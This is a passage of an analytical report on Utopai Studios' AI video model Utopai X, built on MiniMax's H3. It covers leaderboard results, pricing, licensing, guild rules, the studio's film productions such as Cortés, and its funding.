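The critique also argues that the base model limits what further training can achieve. Clip length is one example. H3 generates clips of up to 15 seconds, while 针尖 reports that ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 can generate 30. A three-minute scene therefore takes twelve segments and eleven joins with H3, but six segments and five joins with Seedance. Utopai could try to train H3 on longer clips, but doubling the length quadruples the pairs of patches, so this would be a much bigger job than improving reflections.

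Utopai may also have started from a less complete version of H3 than the one MiniMax sells. The Decoder notes that the public download lacks the prompt module. If Utopai had only that download, it had to replace the module before it could match the hosted service, which would make its small lead a little more impressive.

The ceiling is not an exact limit on scores, though. 毒眸 reports that in late October Utopai X came first on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for silent image-to-video generation, with 1,155 ±19 points. This is the first public sign that its training also helps when a director wants to animate an approved still. The article calls the lead large but doesn't give the runner-up's score, and the margin of error is wide. Without H3's score on the same leaderboard, it's also impossible to tell how much of the result comes from Utopai's work.

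### Nowhere else to go

The most serious weakness, according to 针尖, is that Utopai's training may not carry over to a different base model. The change $\Delta$ adjusts H3's weights, so it could lose much of its effect in models built as differently as Wan and Seedance. Transfer methods might preserve some of that effect, but 针尖 expects that adapting the model afterwards could cost nearly as much as repeating the training.

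A more basic obstacle is that Utopai can't post-train a competitor's model in its own way unless the competitor provides the weights, and neither Wan 3.0 nor Seedance 2.5 appears on Artificial Analysis's late-November list of open models. H3 leads that list with 1,159 points. The highest-scoring model not derived from H3 is LTX-2.5 Fast, from the Israeli company Lightricks, with 939. With a 220-point gap, voters should prefer H3 about 78% of the time.

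So even a perfect method of transfer would be of little use to Utopai at the moment. Utopai's training added 14 points to H3, and it would have to add 220 to LTX just to match H3's starting point. MiniMax could also decide not to publish the weights of its next model. In this respect Utopai depends on MiniMax even more than the critique suggests.

### Fifty-eight days

针尖's last objection is that Utopai has to wait for a new base model before it can start adapting it, while ByteDance can improve Seedance continuously. 针尖 puts the delay for Utopai X at a little over a month, but it was actually 58 days from MiniMax's release of H3's weights, and that time also had to cover testing and collecting votes.

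This was quick work without early access to H3, and it suggests that Utopai and others could adapt a successor quickly too. fal released its own version of H3 in August, within weeks of the download.

Suppose MiniMax published a better base model every six months and Utopai needed two months to adapt each one. Utopai X would be behind MiniMax's newest model for a third of the time. That would be a problem for Utopai X as a product, but PAI's customers might hardly notice, because PAI can send tasks to other companies' models and could offer MiniMax's new one through MiniMax's servers while Utopai adapted it.

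针尖 gives ByteDance as an example of a company that doesn't have to wait. Its app 小云雀 can turn a script of up to 100,000 Chinese characters into a film, and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, gained 221,900 AI-made dramas and animated comics in the first half of 2026. Only about 1,040 of them (0.47%) became hits, but the critique treats the whole cycle of making, rating and sorting as a source of training signals. That is plausible, though 针尖 doesn't show that ByteDance trains Seedance this way. Popularity is also a crude signal for a video model, because a viewer who stops watching after ten seconds may have disliked the plot rather than the visuals.

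Seedance 2.5 scored 1,146 in September, only four points below Utopai X. 针尖 concludes from this that ByteDance's mass of data has nearly caught up with years of Hollywood expertise, but four points is far too small a gap to show which approach works better. Utopai also hasn't disclosed its training data, so the "years of Hollywood data" are partly 针尖's assumption.

The leaderboard does support the general worry. In June, Artificial Analysis had Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 tied for first place with 1,211 points, 112 ahead of the next model. Subtracting 93 points to convert to September's scale, as with H3's August score, gives about 1,118, which is 32 points below Utopai X. In under four months, a score that had led by 112 points had become unremarkable. In October a newcomer, FLUX 3 Max, matched Seedance 2.5 on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for image-to-video with sound.

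### The production system as the lasting asset

机器之心's defence of Utopai was published a day before the critique but covers much of the same ground. It compares a base model to a capable generalist who lacks professional training, which post-training then supplies. It argues that Utopai X's rank disproves the belief that a company has to build its own base model to win. But it concedes that competitors may catch up with any model, and says that what accumulates is knowledge of how films get made, which Utopai collects from more than 20 projects and puts back into PAI.

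The two articles disagree less than their headlines suggest. 针尖 also thinks that adapting an open model makes sense for film companies, and expects listed Chinese companies to spend hundreds of millions on their own models for the same reason. Both accept that Utopai's lead in video quality is temporary. They differ on whether the feedback from productions is valuable enough, and hard enough to copy, to keep Utopai ahead after that.

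The 58 days weaken the claim about feedback. Before August, Utopai's filmmakers were reacting to clips from other models. Their filmed footage and notes on good lighting would still have been useful for training H3, but a list of another model's typical mistakes would have been less useful. There was time for perhaps one round of work on H3 itself. A feedback loop should produce a series of improvements, which a single score at launch can't show.

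The licence may also make it harder to switch base models. H3's standard terms forbid using its outputs to improve any other AI model. Under those terms, Utopai could use pairs of accepted and rejected clips from Utopai X to keep improving Utopai X, but not to train a version of Wan or LTX. It could still use camera footage, drawings and scripts to train those models. Utopai may have negotiated better terms. If it hasn't, some of the data it collects from its productions is tied to H3, as its weights are.

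The defence is more convincing about PAI than about Utopai X. 机器之心 describes artists on *The Most Serious Fart*, Utopai's animated feature, giving feedback on character design, asset consistency and the timing of movements. Much of this feedback can go into PAI's instructions and its choice of references without training a model. If an artist notices that a character's hat changes between shots and Utopai corrects the character sheet template, the fix will also work with the next video model. Competitors can copy a template, but they have to discover the problem first.

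### What a minute costs

针尖 compared Utopai X at $83.70 a minute on PAI's entry plan with H3 at $4.80. This comparison probably contributed more to the impression of a markup than anything else in the article. The H3 price still matched Artificial Analysis's list in late November, but it is for 768p video, while Utopai X produces 1080p. In August, Artificial Analysis listed H3 at $7.80 a minute for 1080p. At that price, Utopai X costs about 11 times as much as H3, compared with about 17 times at the 768p price.

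| | One minute | One pass over 90 minutes | Ten takes of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utopai X, PAI entry plan | $83.70 | $7,533 | $75,330 |
| H3 at 1080p, August price | $7.80 | $702 | $7,020 |
| H3 at 768p | $4.80 | $432 | $4,320 |

The entry plan is impractical for making a feature, because one pass over 90 minutes uses 502,200 credits, almost 42 years of monthly allowances. TV Tech reported in June that PAI also sells annual plans, extra credits and enterprise contracts. Large customers presumably pay less per credit, and Utopai's own productions don't have to pay retail prices.

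The comparison also leaves out people's time. A five-second shot costs $6.98 with Utopai X and $0.40 with H3 at 768p. Suppose an artist who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes preparing and checking each take. That adds $5 to both, for totals of $11.98 and $5.40, and the ratio falls from 17 to 2.2. To cost less overall, Utopai X would then have to need fewer than half as many takes. It wins 52% of its matchups with H3, so picture quality alone is unlikely to reduce the number of takes that much, but PAI might still make it cheaper if its agent saved the artist enough work on each take. The wage and the five minutes are invented, but a production could measure both.

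But a studio that chose H3 would have to find its own way to store references, write long prompts and keep track of versions. It would still need actors or voices, an editor and probably an upscaler with either model. Even $75,000 is a small part of most cinema films' budgets, so the price is more likely to put off individual creators than studios.

### Permission to use H3

针尖 calls H3 open source but doesn't discuss its licence. The licence could matter more to Utopai than a few points on a leaderboard, because the standard version excludes the United States, where Utopai has its headquarters. It also excludes South Korea, where Utopai Studios bought Alquimista Media, and the European Union, where the German company In Good Company is a partner on *Half Moon*. The restrictions also cover displaying H3's outputs, so a film with an American release would need permission wherever Utopai ran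 the model.

Utopai therefore needs permission to use the weights. American companies can request this permission from MiniMax. The commercial licences that Comfy resells don't let customers offer video generation with H3 as a service. PAI's subscribers pay to generate video, so Utopai would probably need an agreement directly with MiniMax.

It isn't clear what agreement the two companies have. A licence is quite plausible, since MiniMax invites applications and benefits when a well-known studio uses its model. Utopai would also have been reckless to let a public leaderboard name a base model it had no right to use. But neither point is direct evidence of a licence. Cecilia Shen said in November 2025 that every model the studio used was fully licensed, but that was eight months before H3 came out.

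The question matters to film buyers because a distributor normally wants documents showing that the producer holds all the rights it is selling. For footage from Utopai X, these should include permission to show H3's outputs in the distributor's territory. The distributor would also want to know how long that permission lasts, since a film can earn money for decades and the right to show some of its shots might depend on a software licence that MiniMax could end.

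### Chinese models in American companies

The model's origin became more sensitive in Washington in November. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) covered a 20 November report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. The chairs found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

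These recommendations are not law, and a studio making family films is not sensitive infrastructure. But they could still affect Utopai if a customer with government contracts decided to avoid all Chinese models. Replacing H3 inside PAI should be technically easy because PAI already offers other video options, but finding an American open model of similar quality would be much harder. Besides H3, Artificial Analysis's late-November list of open models for video with sound contains only Pika's adaptation of H3 and four models from Lightricks.

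## Films, money and buyers after the launch (October to December 2026)

On 22 November 2026, Utopai Studios listed 30 titles on its website: five in production, 21 in development and four "POCs", or proofs of concept. None had been released, and none of the five in production had a release date before 2027.

*Utopai Is Revolutionizing Storytelling*, a feature by Kulkarni on Variety India's website, calls Utopai the "world's largest independent AI-native film and television studio". The site labels the feature "Partner Content", which normally means that the company paid for it. Kulkarni cites Utopai's $1 billion valuation, but that reflects what investors expect. Utopai has no releases, so it can hardly be the largest by output.

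The feature listed all five titles for release in 2027, but by late November Utopai's list was less definite. The feature is more useful for showing how much of the work AI does on each production.

| Title | What AI does | What people do | Release, as listed on 22 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cortés* | Helps recreate the Aztec empire | Act and direct on location | To be announced |
| *Space Nation* | Not specified | Write, direct and act | To be announced |
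| *Journey to the West* | Generates the animation | Write, direct and choose results | Pilot in 2027 |
| *Half Moon* | Selected visual elements | Act and film in live action | None given |
| *The Most Serious Fart* | Assists the artists | Design, storyboard and animate | 2027 |

### *Cortés* and its four directors

*Cortés* has changed more than any of the others. In August 2025 Utopai announced it as two films of about 100 minutes each, directed by Kirk Petruccelli. K5 International, the sales agent, has also listed Martin Weisz as director. On 12 October 2026 Utopai announced that Antonio Banderas would play Cortés. The crew was then shooting in Paris under Paul Mignot, according to Libertad Digital's *Antonio Banderas dará vida a Hernán Cortés en un filme épico* (2026). Four weeks later, Franklin (2026) reported in *Quick News* that Alex Proyas, who made *The Crow* and *Dark City*, was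 replacing Mignot.

*Cortés* has now had four directors in less than 15 months. Films often change directors during development, but the latest change came several weeks into the shoot in Paris and Spain. According to GeekTyrant's *Alex Proyas Takes Over Directing AI-Enabled Historical Epic CORTÉS Starring Antonio Banderas*, the production gave no reason and said that Mignot would stay on in another role. Proyas may want to reshoot some scenes, which could help explain why the film no longer has a release year. The film's current page, Utopai Studios' *Cortés*, describes a single theatrical feature.

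The film uses AI mainly to create digital environments, according to *Reżyser kultowego filmu science fiction, często porównywanego do Matrixa, wraca* (Piwoński, 2026). This is a sensible use, because the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, no longer exists and any production would have to build or generate it. Filming Banderas's face with a camera removes the hardest consistency problem, but the city must still have the same temples and canals from every angle. Cybever tried to solve this problem with its 3D scenes.

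It's less clear whose tools the film will use. Utopai promises "AI-enabled production tools" on its page without naming PAI or Utopai X. In the statement GeekTyrant quotes, Proyas credits the new possibilities to his work on another film, *Heaven*, with Marco Weber and the team at Ex Machina, the studio Weber founded after leaving Utopai. If Ex Machina does most of the AI work on *Cortés*, even a very good film would be weak evidence of PAI's quality.

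The two studios share the cost equally, according to Фильм Про. Utopai takes sales in the United States, Canada, Asia, the Middle East and Africa, and Ex Machina takes Europe, Latin America and Australia. This split is another reason Utopai should expect only part of the $110 million it announced in 2025 for its first two projects.

### The other four productions

*Space Nation* follows young pilots who defend Earth against aliens. Weisz directs all eight episodes and wrote them with Vanessa Coifman. Utopai Studios calls the series one of the first AI productions that a traditional buyer has picked up, but its description does not specify which parts AI makes.

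The episodes last 45 to 60 minutes each, so the series will run for six to eight hours. At five seconds per shot, that is 4,320 to 5,760 shots, about four times as many as in a 100-minute film. Even if the team uses AI on only a quarter of them, it will have to keep roughly a feature's worth of generated shots consistent.

*Journey to the West: The Lost Five Hundred Years* depends on AI the most. Huace, a Chinese company that had already committed to using PAI, is using it to produce the series, and Utopai holds the rights outside China. Haidong Ren directs and Li Zelin is the head writer. The series is set before the classic novel and follows the monk Jin Chanzi through ten reincarnations.

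The plot is a good test of PAI's memory. The monk presumably has to look different in each life and stay the same within it, so the team may need ten sets of character sheets and has to use the right one in every shot. The team has no camera footage to use instead. If the finished series is consistent, it will be the best evidence so far that PAI's stored references work over a long story, though Huace's artists will deserve much of the credit.

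*Half Moon*, Hyo-joo Yang's first feature, relies on PAI far less. It is a live-action drama about a neglected girl and her aunt, who spend a summer on an island in the North Sea. Filming began in Germany in August. The crew uses PAI for a few visual elements, such as turning a swimming pool into open water. Yang could probably finish the film without PAI by using ordinary visual effects or a different location.

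In *The Most Serious Fart*, an unusually earnest fart called Siegfried tries to improve society's opinion of flatulence. Mike Bender is writing and directing the film, based on his children's book. Scott Muller, the casting director of *The Simpsons*, is overseeing the voice casting. Kulkarni reports that the production designer, storyboard artists and animators work in the traditional way, alongside the use of AI.

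The film is the only one of the five works on Utopai's November list with 2027 as the release year for the whole work, although Utopai's separate page for *Space Nation* also gives 2027. If the film is Utopai's first release, it may show more about the company's artists than about its software.

### What Utopai showed at MIPCOM

Utopai was a headline partner of the first AI forum at MIPCOM, the television market in Cannes. Shen gave a keynote there on the opening day, 12 October, when Utopai also announced the casting of Banderas. In a release, MIPCOM's organiser called Shen "one of the most compelling founders of her generation", but she heads one of its sponsors.

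Ex Machina had planned to premiere the pilot of *Space Nation* at the market, and Utopai and Huace released a teaser for *Journey to the West*. Coverage from Cannes is mostly about plots, casts and deals, and includes no independent review of the footage in detail.

The pilot would be much more informative than the teaser, because an editor can build a two-minute teaser from the best seconds of hundreds of clips, while a 45-minute episode has to include awkward footage. A reviewer could count continuity errors, such as changed faces and moved furniture, or report whether the story was good.

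At the market, Utopai also announced a partnership with CJ ENM Studios, a large Korean producer. Paoli-Lebailly (2026) reports in *Utopai Studios (Cecilia Shen)* that the two companies want to develop Korean content and cut the cost of large projects.

### What a buyer has to check

A distributor or broadcaster that buys a film in advance takes several risks, and AI adds to most of them.

The buyer has to know that the producer owns what it is selling. Lawyers check the chain of title, the series of contracts that leads from the writer of the book or script to the producer. They also check that the producer has permission to use every piece of music and footage. Insurers usually want the same documents before they cover the film against copyright claims.

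If *Cortés* contains even one shot generated by Utopai X, both studios have a licensing issue to resolve, because each is selling the film in some territories that MiniMax H3's standard terms exclude.

*Journey to the West* raises the opposite question, whether the producer can stop others from copying the work. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't make a person the author of what a model generates. Copyright can still cover a human-written script and the way people select, arrange and alter the pictures. The monk's story would therefore probably be well protected, though a single generated frame might not be. A buyer of a fully generated series would want records of who did what, and PAI's list of every generation made for a shot could help.

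The buyer also needs proof that performers agreed to any copying or alteration of their faces and voices. Actors normally sign such terms before filming, so a producer who later decides to alter a performance may have to ask the actor for consent.

Continuity is harder to specify in a contract than technical quality. A technician can reject a file for flicker or missing sound, but the parties may disagree about whether a slight change in the shape of a character's nose between shots is a defect. A cautious buyer could ask for a finished ten-minute scene before signing, ideally one with several characters and a return to an earlier location.

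Lenders care most about delivery because buyers pay most of the price when they receive the film. Producers often hire a completion guarantor, a company that promises to pay for finishing the film or to repay the lenders. The guarantor judges the budget and schedule from experience with similar shoots, but it has little experience with AI-generated footage, and Utopai has no record yet of delivering a film on time.

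Contracts may also name essential elements, such as the star, the director or the running time, and let the buyer withdraw if one of them changes. Anyone who bought *Cortés* in 2025 bought two films by Petruccelli and would now receive one by Proyas. Banderas's casting should make many buyers happier with the change, but Utopai or K5 may have had to renegotiate some early deals.

### The guild rules

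Utopai's page for *Space Nation* says production "is expected to take place in alignment with Hollywood guilds". When Utopai Studios (2026) announced the sale to Brazil's Globoplay in May, it listed the guilds as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Directors Guild and the Writers Guild (WGA).

"Alignment" is a loose word because it could describe a producer who follows practices similar to a guild's but can stop, as well as one who has signed the guild's contract and can face a formal complaint for breaking it. The wording also covers only *Space Nation*. Banderas probably has union protection on *Cortés* anyway, since SAG-AFTRA tells its members to work under its contracts even when they film abroad.

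The actors' and writers' strikes of 2023 led to contracts that set the basic AI rules and were due for renewal in 2026. Under the 2023 SAG-AFTRA contract, a producer needs an actor's consent to make or use a digital replica of the actor's voice or likeness. The producer must describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms and usually has to pay for it. The contract also restricts digital changes to a filmed performance, except for ordinary finishing work and changes that leave the performance substantially as the actor gave it.

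That exception matters for PAI. A colourist can warm the light on Banderas's face without changing his performance, but a video model that regenerates the shot also produces a new version of his expression. Even if the result looks almost identical, the producer would be wise to get consent before using it.

The 2023 contract has separate rules for synthetic performers, meaning generated characters who look like real people but don't copy anyone in particular. A producer who wants to use one in place of an actor has to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. An obviously animated monk would not normally count, but a photorealistic pilot in *Space Nation* could. Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026) reported that AI was a critical part of the talks SAG-AFTRA began with the studios in February 2026. The Executive Brief's *SAG-AFTRA rewrites AI-performer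 bargaining rules as Higgsfield ships a $500K AI film* later reported that the union had approved new language pushing producers to bargain over synthetic performers.

The 2023 WGA contract bars AI from receiving credit as an author. A company can't require a writer to use AI, and it must disclose whether any material it gives the writer was generated by AI. PAI's script breakdown seems compatible with these rules because it analyses a finished screenplay rather than writing one.

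The WGA's 2023 contract mainly reserves the guild's right to argue that training AI on written material is unlawful or a breach of the contract, though Duke University describes that year's deals as including protections against such training. PAI's terms allow Utopai to train on what customers upload. A studio that uploaded a guild member's screenplay to PAI could therefore end up in a dispute over training, unless it had paid for a private version or negotiated different terms.

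### Objections from film workers and audiences

Film workers object mainly because they expect to lose work. The Executive Brief reports that some actors in short dramas are already losing roles to AI characters. According to Duke University, the effects could extend across the whole production, from screenwriters to technical crew and actors.

Animators have weaker protection than actors and writers. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, two members of the Animation Guild's negotiating committee urged colleagues in December 2024 to reject a new contract because it would let studios require the use of AI after giving notice. The director of *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* wrote that "studios can replace workers with AI". Members ratified the contract anyway. A standard guild contract would not guarantee that animators stay in charge, so Utopai's promises about *The Most Serious Fart* are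 important to the artists.

Kevin Chong, who became chief operating officer after running Utopai's Korean venture, answers such objections by calling AI a tool, like visual effects. The comparison is fair for *Half Moon*, where an effects company could have extended the water, and mostly fair for *Cortés*, but not for *Journey to the West*, where AI generates all the animation.

It also doesn't address the main complaint. Visual effects created new jobs, and the artists' names fill several minutes of a big film's credits. Utopai pitches AI as a way to make large productions cheaper, and wages are much of what those productions cost. The studio can reply that a film like *Cortés* would otherwise never have employed anyone, since Nicholas Kazan spent more than 30 years trying to get it made. That is a stronger argument than the one about visual effects, but it only covers films that no conventional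 studio would have made.

There is much less evidence on audiences, who can't yet watch any of these films and can only react to the idea. Фильм Про mocked the *Cortés* announcement as the usual studio praise with a taste of silicon, while GeekTyrant was pleased about Proyas and hoped the technology would serve the story. Neither reaction shows whether people will buy tickets.

Banderas had not spoken publicly about working with an AI studio when his casting was announced, according to The News International's *Antonio Banderas becomes latest celebrity to team up with AI studio* (2026).

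### How much cheaper the films could be

Utopai has not announced a budget, crew size or shooting schedule for any of the five productions. It also has not said what they would have cost to make conventionally, so outsiders cannot calculate its savings.

Two executives at other companies have also offered estimates, though both have an interest in large savings. George Strompolos, who runs the AI studio Promise, thinks films combining actors with AI could cost 20% to 50% less, according to eWeek's *AI Film Studios Are Challenging Hollywood’s Traditional Production Model*. For the horror film *Touch Grass*, Promise used a Chinese model to generate a meadow around an actor in real time, so the crew could change locations without rebuilding a set. Axios quotes the other executive, who expects to make five films for the usual cost of one, a saving of 80%.

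The two estimates differ less than they seem to if they refer to different kinds of film. The total saving is

$$S = a \times c,$$

where $a$ is the share of the budget that AI affects and $c$ is how much AI cuts that share. Suppose sets, locations and effects make up 40% of the budget of a historical epic. If AI halves those costs, the film becomes 20% cheaper. Even if AI made them free, the saving could not exceed 40%, because Banderas, the crew and the costumes would cost the same. An 80% saving is only possible when AI replaces most of the production, as in *Journey to the West*.

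A fully generated film can be very cheap. The Executive Brief reports that the start-up Higgsfield spent about $500,000 on the 95-minute film *Hell Grind*, much of it on computing. At the retail price of Utopai X, generating 95 minutes of video costs about $7,950, so $500,000 would pay for generating the film about 63 times. Higgsfield used other tools at other prices, and not all of its budget went to computing, but the comparison suggests that discarded takes, rather than the price of a single clip, account for a large part of such a film's cost.

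### Money and partners

On 2 November Variety reported that Utopai had raised $60 million at a valuation of $1 billion, which would give the investors about 6% of the company.

Forbes had reported the same valuation in May, when the basketball player Carmelo Anthony's production company, Creative 7, invested an undisclosed amount. Either investors valued Utopai no higher after PAI 2.0 and Utopai X, or the November figure includes money raised earlier on the same terms. Utopai's early backers include Tom Ryan, a former president of Paramount+, according to Forbes.

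Sixty million dollars is a lot for a software company of Utopai's size but not for a studio with five productions. *Gods of Egypt*, the last big film Proyas directed, reportedly cost about $140 million. Utopai shares the cost of four of its titles and, as far as its website shows, is funding *The Most Serious Fart* alone. It needs the rest of the $60 million to develop PAI, so it will probably depend on pre-sales, co-producers and loans, like a conventional independent studio.

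The Variety article mainly covered Hans Ku's appointment as chief product officer. C21Media's *Utopai hires Disney AI and engineering exec Hans Ku* introduced the company to television buyers as an "IP and franchise development company", a description that omits software. Utopai had also reorganised its Asian business in August. Hyun Park, the founder of Alquimista Media, became president for the region, and Chong took charge of operations for the whole company. Utopai Studios said it had about 25 projects at the time.

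In September, Utopai agreed to work with DeNA, a Japanese company best known for mobile games. They are exploring how PAI could assist with characters, backgrounds and scene design in anime, while creators make the final decisions. "Exploring" suggests a trial rather than a large order. Anime would still be a useful test for Utopai X, because most of the prompts behind its leaderboard rank are for photorealistic video.

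Investors were interested in video AI well beyond Utopai. The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* describes a "quiet renaissance" in video AI while much of the industry focused on personal assistants. Jeffrey Katzenberg, who co-founded DreamWorks, is starting an AI film company with the former head of OpenAI's Sora app. Higgsfield is also worth more than $1 billion.

Established studios have also been buying AI companies or partnering with them. Forbes reports that Netflix paid up to $600 million for InterPositive, Ben Affleck's AI filmmaking company, and that Lionsgate partnered with the video model developer Runway. Disney made a $1 billion deal with OpenAI in December 2025, but it collapsed in April when OpenAI shut down Sora. A feature can take two years to make, so a studio that relies on one outside model has to plan for the possibility that the model will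 be shut down before the film is finished.
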